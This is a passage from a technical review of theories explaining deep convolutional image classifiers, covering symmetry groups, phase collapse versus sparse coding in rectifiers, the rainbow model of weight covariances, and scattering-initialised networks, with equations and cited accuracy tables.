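where $\bar g$ transforms the previous layer without changing the class, and $g$ only moves numbers from one place to another within the new layer, including between channels. If $\bar g$ and $g$ are both translations, this is the ordinary covariance of a convolution. A complicated change has become a simple shift, and the next layer can reduce its effect with filters that act along the channels.

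Averaging along channels could also merge classes. Mallat suggests that the network avoids this by sending similar images of different classes to separate groups of channels, which later averages don't mix. Deep layers would then need many specialised channels, each responding to one pattern despite a wide range of changes to it.

Mallat proves that if each layer keeps the symmetries of the previous one and adds new ones, then every layer is a convolution along the symmetries found so far. Ordinary networks are guaranteed to have this structure only for translation. Training only adjusts filters and never computes the symmetries explicitly, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

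A direct test would search an ordinary trained network for an ordering of its channels such that some class-preserving change to an image shifts the responses along it. The same shift should appear for images not used in the search, and the next layer's weights should follow the same pattern. Channel order in a trained network is arbitrary, so a flexible search might find apparent shifts by chance. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how often that happens.

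Jacobsen, Oyallon and colleagues (2017), in *Multiscale Hierarchical Convolutional Networks*, instead built the structure into a twelve-layer network. They arranged its channels along several learned axes, called attributes, and made each layer a convolution along the attributes as well as across the image. The final layer sums over every attribute except the one that represents the class, so shifts along the earlier attributes can't change the answer. The network had an error of 8.6% on CIFAR-10, and its two versions had only about 0.1 and 0.34 million weights. On CIFAR-100 the error was 38%, about 4 percentage points higher than that of a similar ordinary network with roughly ten times as many weights.

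An accurate network can therefore have the structure that Mallat described. That doesn't show that ordinary training produces this structure, or that the attributes correspond to meaningful changes in the image. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that a shift along an attribute usually doesn't correspond to any transformation of the image. Even with rotated filters, shifting the channels without also rotating the positions gives responses that no image would produce.

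In his thesis on the same networks, *Analyzing and Introducing Structures in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Oyallon (2017) used examples to investigate what these shifts mean. He shifted the responses to one image along an attribute and searched the dataset for the image whose responses were closest to the result. Because the search always returns some image, such examples can suggest what an attribute represents but can't establish a symmetry.

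Oyallon also measured distances between images of the same class in a more conventional network trained on CIFAR-10, and found that they generally shrink with depth. The hypothesis predicts this, but so would almost any account of a network that ends by grouping images into classes. The rotation invariance in the ImageNet hybrid is more specific evidence, because the network learned it without researchers imposing it. But the scattering transform had already arranged the channels by angle, and researchers knew to look for rotation symmetry.

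## Whether rectifiers work by removing phase or by creating sparsity

In Zarka, Thiry and colleagues' sparse-coding network, the rectifiers act as thresholds that set weak matches to zero. The scattering transform has no threshold and uses a modulus to remove the phase of wavelet coefficients. An ordinary rectifier with a bias can do some of both, so its success in classification could come from discarding weak responses as clutter (sparsity) or from making the output insensitive to the exact position of a feature (phase removal).

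### The even and odd parts of a rectifier

Any function of a real number is the sum of an even part, which gives the same output for $a$ and $-a$, and an odd part, whose output changes sign when $a$ does. For a rectifier without a bias,

$$\rho(a)=\tfrac12|a|+\tfrac12a.$$

The even part drops the sign, and the odd part is linear. A bias of $-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ positive, changes both parts:

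$$\rho(a-\lambda)=\tfrac12\,\rho(|a|-\lambda)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(a)\,\rho(|a|-\lambda).$$

The odd part is now half of a soft thresholding, a noise-removal operation that sets numbers with magnitude below $\lambda$ to zero and moves the rest towards zero by $\lambda$. The table shows the calculation for some coefficients with $\lambda=1$.

| Coefficient $a$ | Rectifier $\rho(a-1)$ | Even part | Odd part |
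| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both parts remove the weak coefficients, so both make the output sparser. They differ in how they treat 3 and −3, which could come from an edge that goes from dark to light and one that goes from light to dark. The odd part still distinguishes these edges and the even part does not. (A positive bias creates no dead zone around zero, so the thresholding interpretation applies only to negative ones.)

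### What a shift does to a wavelet coefficient

A complex wavelet coefficient has a phase where a real one has a sign. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, prove that shifting an image $x$ by a small $\tau$ approximately multiplies the coefficient by $e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau}$, where $\xi$ is the wavelet's central frequency. The error is at most $\sigma|\tau|\,\|x\|$ for a wavelet of norm 1 and bandwidth $\sigma$. The multiplier has modulus 1, so a small shift rotates the coefficient's phase but barely changes its modulus.

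Suppose a coefficient has modulus 10 and the wavelet's ripples repeat every 8 pixels. Each pixel of shift then changes the phase by 45 degrees. The table leaves out the small error and uses a threshold of 2.

| Shift in pixels | Real part | Real part, soft-thresholded | Absolute value of real part | Modulus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
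| 3 | −7.1 | −5.1 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 4 | −10 | −8 | 10 | 10 |
| Average over shifts 0 to 7 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 10 |

Suppose a second class contains the same pattern with a modulus of 4. If the pattern can appear anywhere, the real part ranges from −10 to 10 in the first class and from −4 to 4 in the second, with an average of zero in both. No single cutoff on the real part separates the classes, and soft thresholding leaves both averages at zero, but a cutoff of 7 on the modulus separates them.

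The same argument applies to any class in which shifting an image does not change how likely it is. Every wavelet coefficient then averages to zero, and the average image of the class is a uniform colour, so a linear classifier has very little to use. Photographs satisfy this assumption only for small shifts, since the sky is usually at the top and the subject is often near the centre.

Guth and colleagues call the removal of wavelet phase by a modulus phase collapse. The absolute value of a real coefficient achieves only part of it, because it still varies between 0 and 10 as the image moves. Mallat, Zhang and Rochette (2018), in *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks*, work out how much phase a rectifier retains. A real filter whose ripples are offset by an angle $\alpha$ gives $|z|\cos(\varphi-\alpha)$, where $\varphi$ is the phase of the complex coefficient $z$.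 Rectifying this gives

$$|z|\left(\tfrac1\pi+\tfrac12\cos(\varphi-\alpha)+\tfrac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2(\varphi-\alpha)-\dots\right).$$

The first term depends on the modulus but not the phase. The second is the odd part, and the rest belong to the even part. Adding the outputs of several filters with evenly spaced offsets cancels most of the terms that depend on phase. With four filters, the sum in the example varies between 10 and 14.1 as the image moves, and with eight filters it varies by only about 8%.

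A network of real filters and rectifiers can therefore remove the phase if it has such groups of filters and the next layer gives them equal weights. It can also keep the phase, since $\rho(a)-\rho(-a)=a$ recovers the original coefficient from two filters of opposite sign. Keeping the phase is sometimes useful. Mallat and colleagues point out that scrambling the signs of an image's wavelet coefficients destroys its geometric structures, because the phases at different scales line up at features such as edges.

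### A network that uses both

In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) gave each mechanism its own role. They measured success by the Fisher ratio, which compares the distances between class averages with the spread within each class. A network can raise this ratio by moving the averages apart or by reducing the spread.

Rectifiers can move the class averages apart. Suppose a coefficient follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in another. The class averages are equal before the rectifier and about 0.4 and 1.2 after it. If the filters come in pairs of opposite sign, the layer also loses no information, so the best linear classifier on its output is at least as good as the best one on its input.

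Soft thresholding can reduce the spread. In the theorem for this case, each image is one of its class's templates plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coefficients. If each template has only a few large coefficients, most of the others are mostly noise, and a threshold of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log d}$ removes nearly all of it. The noise's contribution to the spread then grows like $\log d$ instead of $d$, and the class averages move only slightly. Zarka and colleagues say these bounds explain the rise in the Fisher ratio qualitatively but don't give its precise size.

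The relative importance of the two mechanisms depends on the data. With one learned layer and a linear classifier, the error on MNIST fell from 7.4% on raw pixels to 1.3% with an absolute value and 1.4% with soft thresholding. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 60.5% to 28.1% with an absolute value and 34.8% with soft thresholding. MNIST digits are centred, so their class averages are already distinct, and reducing the spread within each class is enough. Objects in CIFAR-10 appear in many positions, so the class averages are nearly uniform images, and the network first has to separate these averages.

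The deep version alternates the two operations. Each stage applies fixed wavelets at four phases, followed by rectifiers. It then combines the channels separately at each position with a 1×1 operator and applies a soft threshold across channels. Only the 1×1 operators and the final linear classifier are learned. This network matched a ResNet of moderate depth on CIFAR-10 and came close on ImageNet. Each thresholding step raised the Fisher ratio on CIFAR-10, the last one from 25 to 40.

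The thresholding steps clearly helped, but each came after a layer of rectified wavelets, so the experiment doesn't show whether thresholding would work if nothing in the network removed phase.

### Removing one mechanism

Guth and colleagues tested this a year later. They kept the fixed wavelets $W$ and the learned 1×1 operators $P_j$ but made the modulus the only nonlinearity:

$$x_{j+1}=|WP_jx_j|.$$

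In a second version, each layer also passes on the coefficients $WP_jx_j$ themselves, so later layers can use their phases. The table gives accuracy in percent for both papers' networks, all with linear classifiers.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed scattering | 72.3 | 27.0 |
| Rectified wavelets and learned 1×1 operators (2020) | 87.2 | 57.7 |
| The same with soft thresholding (2020) | 92.0 | 68.6 |
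| Modulus only (2021) | 88.3 | 64.1 |
| Modulus, with phases also passed on (2021) | 92.3 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 91.2 | 69.8 |

A network can therefore reach the accuracy of these ResNets without thresholds or learned biases in its hidden layers. Guth and colleagues then replaced the modulus with functions that keep the phase and change only the size of each coefficient. The next table gives the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10.

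| Nonlinearity | Output only | Original coefficients also passed on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modulus | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| Soft thresholding | 63.3 | 77.5 |
| Hyperbolic tangent of the modulus | 59.3 | 80.8 |
| Sigmoid of the modulus | 61.5 | 83.0 |
| Soft-sign of the modulus | 60.1 | 80.5 |

In the first column, every function that keeps the phase does worse than fixed scattering, which removes phase but has no learned 1×1 operators between its layers.

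Two theorems suggest why stacking thresholds adds little. The first shows that as a representation becomes sparser, more of its randomness lies in the phases. The second shows that in the extreme case, where the phases are uniformly random and independent of the moduli, no change of basis can reduce the sum of the moduli by more than a fixed fraction. This sum is a common measure of sparsity, and the fraction is numerically estimated at about 11%. A second threshold therefore has little left to remove unless something collapses the phases first. This may also explain why earlier sparse-coding networks worked, since their non-negative codes dropped signs as well as weak coefficients.

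### "Necessary and sufficient"

Guth and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than the experiments support. They conclude that phase collapse is "both necessary and sufficient" to separate image classes linearly on complex datasets, and Guth (2022), in a summary of the work, describes phase collapse as the mechanism at play in deep networks.

The evidence that phase collapse is sufficient to match ResNet accuracy comes from a specially designed network. Its best version keeps the phases available, which improves accuracy by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on ImageNet, so removing every phase was not sufficient to match the ResNets. It is also much larger, with 83.1 million parameters on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.27 million for ResNet-20, and 62.8 million on ImageNet compared with 11.7 million for ResNet-18. Guth and colleagues attribute its size to the wavelets, which multiply the number of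 channels entering each learned operator. Even if phase collapse is enough to reach a certain accuracy, a ResNet with the same accuracy could be relying on a different mechanism.

The evidence for necessity is stronger because it includes tests on an ordinary architecture. Guth and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with learned spatial filters, no biases and several nonlinearities.

| ResNet-18 | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
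| --- | --- |
| Rectifier, with biases | 69.8 |
| Rectifier, no biases | 67.4 |
| Absolute value, no biases | 64.7 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, no biases | 55.4 |
| Soft-sign, no biases | 50.7 |
| Soft thresholding, no biases | 50.0 |

Dropping the sign makes performance 2.7 points worse than with the rectifier, while keeping it makes performance at least 12 points worse. The odd part of the rectifier probably contributes something, but the even part matters far more.

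However, the lack of biases limits this result. If every nonlinearity is odd and no layer adds a constant, inverting the contrast of an image reverses the sign of every feature, so evidence for a class in the original becomes evidence against it in the negative. Biases remove this restriction. For example, $\tanh(a+1)+\tanh(-a+1)$ is about 1.52 at $a=0$ and 0.04 at both $a=3$ and $a=-3$, so two units that each keep the sign can together drop it. The experiment therefore suggests that an accurate classifier needs some way to drop signs, but not that the nonlinearity itself must do it. It also does not show that the filters inside an ordinary ResNet form the groups needed to compute a complex modulus.

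There is evidence of such groups in the first layers of trained networks. Guth and colleagues reproduce a figure in which AlexNet's first filters pair up as two phases of the same complex filter. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, oriented ripple filters in vision models almost always come in pairs of opposite sign, and some units in the next layer respond to the same patterns but are less sensitive to their position.

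Max pooling can also approximate a modulus, because a filter's response oscillates and the largest of several neighbouring values is usually close to a peak, whose height is the modulus. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* proves that the approximation works for most filter frequencies. It fails, for instance, when the pooled values are one full period apart, because they are all at the same point in the cycle.

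*From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) used this similarity to modify the first layers of two networks. In 32 of AlexNet's 64 first-layer channels, it replaced wavelet-like real filters and max pooling with complex filters and a modulus, and then trained the network on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 55.7%, and small shifts changed the top label about 13% less often. In ResNet-34, with 24 modified channels, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 72.8%, and small shifts changed the top label about 5% less often. These networks evidently did not need the phase that the modified channels discarded.

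None of this evidence covers the deeper layers, where a filter combines many channels and has no obvious phase. One could test an ordinary trained network by finding groups of channels that behave like the real and imaginary parts of one coefficient, rotating their phase while keeping the modulus fixed, and measuring how much later layers change. If the network collapses phase, the rotation should affect later layers much less than a random change of the same size.

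### Swapping phases inside trained classifiers

An experiment in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. In 1981, Alan Oppenheim and Jae Lim combined the Fourier magnitudes of one picture with the Fourier phases of another, and the result looked like the picture that supplied the phases. Yıldırım made the same swap in the hidden layers of trained classifiers.

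The experiment used 2,488 pairs of images from different classes. At a chosen layer, Yıldırım combined the magnitudes from image A with the phases from image B, ran the remaining layers, and recorded whether the predicted class was A's or B's. With 100 possible classes, guessing would match B about 1% of the time. The definition of "phase" varied between networks, and for real numbers it was usually the sign. The table gives results for the last block of each network.

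| Network | What Yıldırım swapped | Predictions matching B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM2D, with complex-valued layers | Angle of each complex number | 76 |
| GFNet, which filters in the Fourier domain | Sign of each number | 75 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | Sign of each number | 91 |
| ResNet-50 | Sign of each number before the rectifier | 88 |

Yıldırım also replaced each image's magnitudes with averages over a batch of images. Accuracy stayed near its original level in every network except ResNet-50, where it fell almost to chance. Randomising the phases reduced accuracy to about 2%. In another control, Yıldırım kept A's magnitudes and took the phases from a third image. At an early layer of PRISM2D, 76.4% of predictions matched the third image and only 1.4% still matched B. The transplanted phases therefore determine the prediction, and general damage to the representation does not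 fully explain the effect.

### Fourier phase and wavelet phase

Classifiers could work by removing phase even though their predictions depend on it heavily, because the Fourier phases in these experiments and the wavelet phases in phase collapse describe different things. A Fourier component extends across a whole image or feature map, and the phases of all the components together determine where everything is. The phase of a wavelet coefficient only describes how the ripples line up within the small area that the wavelet covers.

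Suppose a row of 100 pixels contains a burst of ripples near pixel 20. The modulus of its wavelet coefficients is a smooth bump at pixel 20. Moving the burst by one pixel can change the wavelet phase by 45 degrees but hardly changes the bump. Moving the burst to pixel 50 moves the bump there too, which changes only the Fourier phases of the output. Phase collapse thus removes the fine position of the ripples but keeps the coarse position of the burst in the Fourier phases of the next layer.

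The results for ResNet-50 are consistent with this account. When Yıldırım swapped the Fourier phases of whole feature maps, about 70% of predictions followed the phases near the second block, but the proportion fell in later blocks. Just before the final pooling, swapping only the average of each channel transferred the class in 93% of cases. The network seems to gradually convert information about spatial arrangement into averages that don't depend on position. Any theory in which later layers remove spatial variation would predict this, so these results don't specifically support phase collapse.

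The sign swaps in ResNet-50 fit a sparse code at least as well as they fit an explanation based on phase. The sign of a number before the rectifier decides whether the unit is on or off, so giving A's numbers the signs of B's turns on exactly the units that B would activate, at strengths taken from A. The predictions mostly follow B, so in the late blocks it matters more which units are active than how strongly they respond.

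PRISM2D comes closer to contradicting the claim that phase collapse is necessary. Its activation function keeps the angle of each complex number and changes only the modulus, like the functions that did poorly in Guth and colleagues' tests. PRISM2D still reaches about 78% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. But each block also multiplies two learned linear functions of the same signal. If one gives $z$ and the other its complex conjugate, the product is $|z|^2$, which has no phase. PRISM2D can therefore collapse phase through this product, and Yıldırım's experiments don't test whether it does.

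The two sets of experiments also test different things. Yıldırım altered the signals inside trained networks, whereas Guth and colleagues trained new networks with different nonlinearities. A network that has learned to use signs will fail if someone scrambles them, even if the same architecture could have learned to classify nearly as well without them. The results therefore do not conflict, but neither shows how much of an ordinary rectifier's benefit comes from collapsing local phase in the deeper layers.

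## Explaining learned weights

Phase collapse and sparse coding describe what a layer's operations do, whatever the values of its learned weights. The sparse-coding network of Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, for example, would still compute a sparse code with a random dictionary. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) calls such an explanation generic, because it fits every setting of the weights. A specific explanation depends on the weights of one trained network.

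Mechanistic interpretability looks for specific explanations of a trained network by searching it for features and the circuits that connect them. Two other attempts stay closer to scattering. The rainbow model describes learned weights as random draws from a distribution with a few important directions. Zhang and colleagues start training from an exact scattering transform and try to keep the network near it.

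### Matching two training runs

Training the same architecture twice from different random weights gives two networks with similar accuracy but different weights. Comparing the weights entry by entry is uninformative, because each layer can express the same information along different axes. Suppose a layer of one network outputs (3, 1) for an image, and a neuron in the next layer has weights (2, 0), so it computes 6. In the other network, the layer outputs (1.8, 2.6), which is the same vector rotated by about 37 degrees. A neuron with weights (1.6, 1.2) then also computes 6. The two neurons do the same job, but their weights match only after one set is rotated.

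Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, find the rotation by running both networks on the same images. If $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ are the outputs of the same layer in the two networks, they solve

$$\min_{A^TA=I}\;\mathbb E\,\|A\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\|^2,$$

where $A$ can be a rotation, a reflection or both. The solution has a closed form. Writing the average product $\mathbb E[\phi'(x)\phi(x)^T]$ as $USV^T$, its singular value decomposition, gives $A=UV^T$. A neuron with weights $w$ in the next layer of the first network then corresponds to one with weights $Aw$ in the second.

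### The rainbow model

The model treats the neurons of a layer as independent draws from one distribution. In the Gaussian version, the only thing to learn about layer $j$ is its weight covariance $C_j$, the table of average products between pairs of incoming weights. (This is statistical covariance, unrelated to covariance to translation.) The layer responds strongly to directions in which its weights have a large variance.

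To generate a new network from a trained one, Guth and colleagues first draw the neurons of layer 1 from a Gaussian with covariance $C_1$. They run the training images through this layer and compute the rotation $\hat A_1$ that aligns its outputs with those of the trained network. They rotate $C_2$ to match, draw layer 2, and continue upwards. Each layer's weights are

$$W_j=G_j\,\hat C_j^{1/2},\qquad \hat C_j=\hat A_{j-1}^{T}\,C_j\,\hat A_{j-1},$$

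where the entries of $G_j$ are independent standard normal numbers. At the top they rotate the trained classifier's weights in the same way. In a convolutional network the procedure applies to the weights across channels, which are the same at every position.

Random neurons can still give a predictable function because the next layer depends only on the dot products between their outputs for different images. Each dot product is an average over neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges as the layer gets wider. Two sets of outputs with the same dot products differ only by a rotation, and the next layer's weights, rotated the same way, cancel it.

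Guth and colleagues prove that for one layer of $d$ neurons, the squared error left after alignment is at most a constant times $d^{-\eta}$, with

$$\eta=\frac{\alpha-1}{2(2\alpha-1)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how fast the variance of the outputs falls from one principal direction to the next. With $\alpha=2$, halving the bound takes 64 times as many neurons. In trained networks $\alpha$ is close to 1, and at $\alpha=1.1$ halving the bound would take about 17 million times as many, so the theorem guarantees very little at realistic widths. It also relies on the model's assumptions that neurons are independent given the earlier layers and that layers depend on each other only through rotations. Experiments are needed to check whether training produces such weights.

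### Alignment and low rank in trained networks

Guth and colleagues trained seven-layer scattering networks on CIFAR-10 at widths that span a factor of 64. These networks use the phase-collapse architecture, which fixes the wavelets and learns only how to mix channels. The mismatch remaining after rotation fell with width in every layer. They computed the rotations from training images and measured the mismatch on test images, so overfitting can't explain the result. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the mismatch fell in most layers, but in the last few it was still about as large as the outputs at the greatest width tested.

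In networks with three hidden layers, the weight covariances also converged after alignment. In a layer 128 neurons wide, removing all but about 30 directions did not reduce accuracy. The removed directions looked like noise left over from the initial weights. A covariance of rank 30 over 128 inputs has about 3,400 free parameters, compared with 16,384 weights in a layer with 128 inputs and 128 neurons. On ImageNet, the number of important directions grew with depth from about 10 to about 60 in both a scattering network and ResNet-18.

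The directions in which a layer's input varies most can be computed without labels, yet they capture nearly as much of the weights' variance as the best possible choice of directions. The approximation is worse in deeper layers. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) proves that if training always selects the directions of greatest input variance, then under some further conditions two networks trained on separate samples of the same data end up with nearly the same subspaces. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the premise about training is reasonable for early layers and weaker for late ones.

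### Drawing new weights

The strongest test of the Gaussian model replaces every learned convolutional weight with a random draw from the model. At the largest width, the trained CIFAR-10 network had 92% accuracy. The redrawn network reached 85% with the rotated classifier and 89% with a retrained one. Narrower networks lost more accuracy.

An accuracy of 89% means that the covariances hold most of what the network learned. Guth and colleagues note that most methods that learn no features stay below 83%, but they also cite one that reaches 90% with a kernel derived from an infinitely wide convolutional network. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore possible without learned covariances, though apparently not with this architecture.

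Guth and colleagues tracked the neurons of one layer during training, along the principal directions of the layer's final weight covariance. Training stretched the whole population along the leading directions, one after another, and hardly changed the neurons' positions relative to each other. Undoing the stretch nearly recovers the random starting weights. A Gaussian fits the trained weights because they started out random and training did little more than rescale them along certain axes.

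Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, derive a mechanism that could produce such covariances. Let $w$ be a neuron's incoming weights and $\omega$ its outgoing ones. Near the start of training, if the surrounding layers stay fixed, the two approximately obey

$$\dot w = c\,A^T\omega,\qquad \dot\omega = c\,Aw,$$

where the matrix $A$ (not the alignment rotation) records how the label correlates with products of lower-layer outputs and upper-layer sensitivities. If $A$ maps a direction $v$ to $s$ times a direction $u$, and its transpose maps $u$ back to $s$ times $v$, then the sum $w\cdot v+\omega\cdot u$ grows like $e^{cst}$. The neurons that come to detect $v$ are then the same ones that pass on $u$. A few fast-growing pairs give both layers low-rank covariances that are linked through the neurons they share. The derivation covers only early training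 from very small weights, so it doesn't establish that a fully trained network follows the rainbow model.

### Where the Gaussian version fails

The construction depends on fixed wavelet filters. In an ordinary CNN, many learned spatial filters are ripples with one direction and one frequency. A single Gaussian can match the covariance of such filters, but each sample from it blends ripples of many directions and so lacks the learned filters' selectivity. Even with fixed wavelets, Guth and colleagues found the Gaussian model inadequate on ImageNet at practical network widths. They suggest a mixture of Gaussians, which would allow for groups of specialised neurons.

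Other experiments test the model's assumption that individual neuron axes don't matter. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applied random rotations to frozen layers of an ordinary CNN with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and retrained the remaining layers. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell considerably. The rainbow model allows random axes only in wide networks, so the drop may have occurred because this network was too narrow, but the result shows that the assumption does not hold for CNNs in general.

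Evidence on whether separately trained networks find the same neurons is mixed. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* found that the neurons of two trained networks matched less well than those of two random networks, except in the narrowest networks tested. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found similar axes in CNNs trained from different starting weights, and across two architectures and two datasets. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) measured how much better neurons match between two training runs than randomly rotated axes do, using language models with 14 to 410 million weights. The advantage was close to zero before training, and most of it appeared late in training. If the same happens in large CNNs, covariances alone will miss part of what those networks learn.

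### Encodings shared between datasets

If learned covariances are similar across tasks, they reflect something about natural images rather than one set of labels. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked for such similarities in VGG networks, which are CNNs without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. They first compared the principal patterns of the spatial filters. Nearly the same small set of patterns appeared in every layer from the second on, for filters of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels and for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It even appeared in a network trained on random labels.

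They then froze ten spatial filters, five of these patterns and their negatives, and trained only the mixing of channels. The simplified network kept most of the original's accuracy. With this simplification, they could also align and compare channel covariances between networks trained on different datasets, with all images reduced to 32×32 pixels. The leading directions of the covariances were similar across datasets for a range of layers, even between two sets of ImageNet classes that did not overlap. The similarity decreased in layers closer to the classifier.

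Random labels gave a different result for the channels. The similarity between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the similarity expected after a random rotation and 1 is the most that sampling noise allows. Two networks trained on different random labels resembled each other closely up to the fifth layer. The channel covariances therefore distinguish a network that has learned real categories from one that has memorised arbitrary answers, which the architecture and the spatial patterns cannot do.

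Guth and Ménard conclude that shared encodings explain why features learned on one dataset transfer to another. This is plausible, but they measured the similarity of weights in a single family of networks and didn't test whether that similarity predicts how well features transfer. They also didn't interpret the shared channel directions individually, so what each one detects remains unknown.

### Starting from a known algorithm

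Zhang and colleagues start with weights whose meaning they know, so they don't have to interpret unknown ones. They treat a texture as a sample from a random process whose statistics are the same everywhere, so each scattering coefficient of a large image estimates one average of that process. Ordinary training would usually destroy this meaning. They call this problem the algorithmic alignment gap.

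The network is a CNN with 5×5 filters that initially computes a scattering transform exactly, with no mixing between channels. Training first fits a linear classifier and then adjusts all the weights. This second stage can change every pixel of the filters, unlike parametric scattering, and can mix neighbouring channels. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ pulls the filters toward their starting values.

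A generalisation bound motivates the penalty. If the weights stay within a distance $R$ of the start, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}_\gamma+4\sqrt{\frac{R^2h\ln(4dh)/\tau^2+\ln(6M/\delta)}{M-1}}.$$

The training error counts every image whose correct class does not outscore every other class by more than $\gamma$. $M$ is the number of training images, $d$ the number of weight matrices and $h$ their largest dimension. Changes of size $\tau$ in the weight matrices must change every score by less than $\gamma/4$. The proof centres one Gaussian distribution on the initial weights and another of the same width on the trained weights. The divergence between the two distributions grows with the square of the distance between their centres, which gives the $R^2$ term.

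The bound is too loose to certify a network trained on little data. With 300 images and $\delta=0.05$, it allows a gap of 75 percentage points even if the weights have not moved. Zhang and colleagues use it as a design principle rather than a numerical guarantee. The distance $R$ also includes the classifier's movement, which the penalty does not limit.

### Results on four image collections

The experiments used DTD (47 kinds of texture), EuroSAT (satellite images of land use), MINC-2500 (materials in everyday photographs) and SuroTex (a large texture collection). Zhang and colleagues left out older texture benchmarks such as CUReT because fixed scattering already does well on them. The three baselines were fixed scattering, the same CNN with random starting weights, and the 2020 network of Zarka, Guth and Mallat, which combines fixed wavelets with learned channel mixing and thresholding.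 The table gives test accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest training sets.

| Dataset and share of training images | Fine-tuned, $\lambda=0$ | Fine-tuned, $\lambda=1$ | Fixed scattering | Random start | 2020 network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTD, 10% | 19.3 | 19.1 | 17.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD, all | 43.3 | 40.8 | 35.4 | 34.1 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 64.8 | 62.8 | 27.8 | 45.4 | 43.9 |
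| EuroSAT, all | 94.5 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| MINC-2500, 0.2% | 15.6 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| MINC-2500, all | 57.2 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 55.4 | 69.6 |
| SuroTex, 2% | 60.1 | 58.9 | 34.7 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, all | 98.9 | 97.6 | 94.6 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

Scattering initialization helps most when there are few training images. On the smallest EuroSAT set, which has eight or nine images per class, it beats random initialization by 19 points. On MINC-2500, the collection least like pure texture, the 2020 network is clearly ahead once 5% of the training images are available, and it leads by 12 points with all of them. None of the baselines was a pretrained network, so the experiments don't show whether scattering initialization is the best option when labels are scarce.

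The starting point helped accuracy more than the penalty did. Of the three penalty strengths tested, zero gave the highest accuracy in 25 of the 31 combinations of dataset and training-set size, and the strongest never gave the highest. On the full MINC-2500 set, the strongest penalty cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 20 points to 3, as expected from the bound, but lowered test accuracy by 7 points.

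Zhang and colleagues tested whether the filters were still wavelets by checking that they averaged to nearly zero and measuring their distance from the closest Morlet wavelet. The typical fine-tuned filter averaged much closer to zero than filters trained from a random start, although the averages of the worst fine-tuned filters moved further from zero as the training set grew. Fine-tuned filters were also closer to Morlet wavelets than randomly started filters that had moved equally far. With $\lambda=1$, the directions, frequencies and bandwidths of the fitted wavelets barely changed. Without a penalty, they changed substantially on every dataset except EuroSAT, so the original interpretation usually fits the most accurate version least well. Even if every filter is still a wavelet, the outputs need not be scattering coefficients, because the network can now mix channels.

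### Explaining networks or building explicable ones

Zhang and colleagues mostly build explicable networks. Their method gives a specific explanation of a network kept close to a known algorithm, but it can't be applied to a CNN someone else has already trained. On MINC-2500, the best-performing network keeps its wavelets fixed and learns how to combine channels, so its advantage probably comes from the weights that most need explaining, which the wavelet interpretation doesn't cover.

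The rainbow model does address those weights, and parts of it apply to ordinary networks such as ResNet-18, which has low-rank weight covariances and in which most layers align better as they get wider. But the full model, in which covariances are enough to rebuild the network, has succeeded only on CIFAR-10 with fixed wavelets. It also takes the covariances from a trained network instead of deriving them from the images and labels. It shows that a network stores what it has learned in a few directions per layer, but doesn't explain why those directions separate a cat from a dog. A version that could resample the spatial filters of an ordinary ResNet and keep its accuracy on ImageNet would be much stronger evidence that the model describes trained networks in general.

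## The information bottleneck account of deep learning

According to the information bottleneck account, training keeps the information that predicts the label and discards much of the rest. The account describes this process without referring to individual weights. Its main architect was Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (Quanta Magazine, 2017) quotes his summary that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting."

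### Sufficient and minimal statistics

A statistic $T$ is any summary of the input $X$. It is sufficient for the label $Y$ if it keeps all the information that $X has about $Y$, so that $I(Y;T)=I(Y;X)$. The input itself is always sufficient, but Shwartz-Ziv (2022) points out in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that it only copies information and extracts nothing. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. By the data processing inequality, it then has the smallest $I(X;T)$ of all sufficient statistics.

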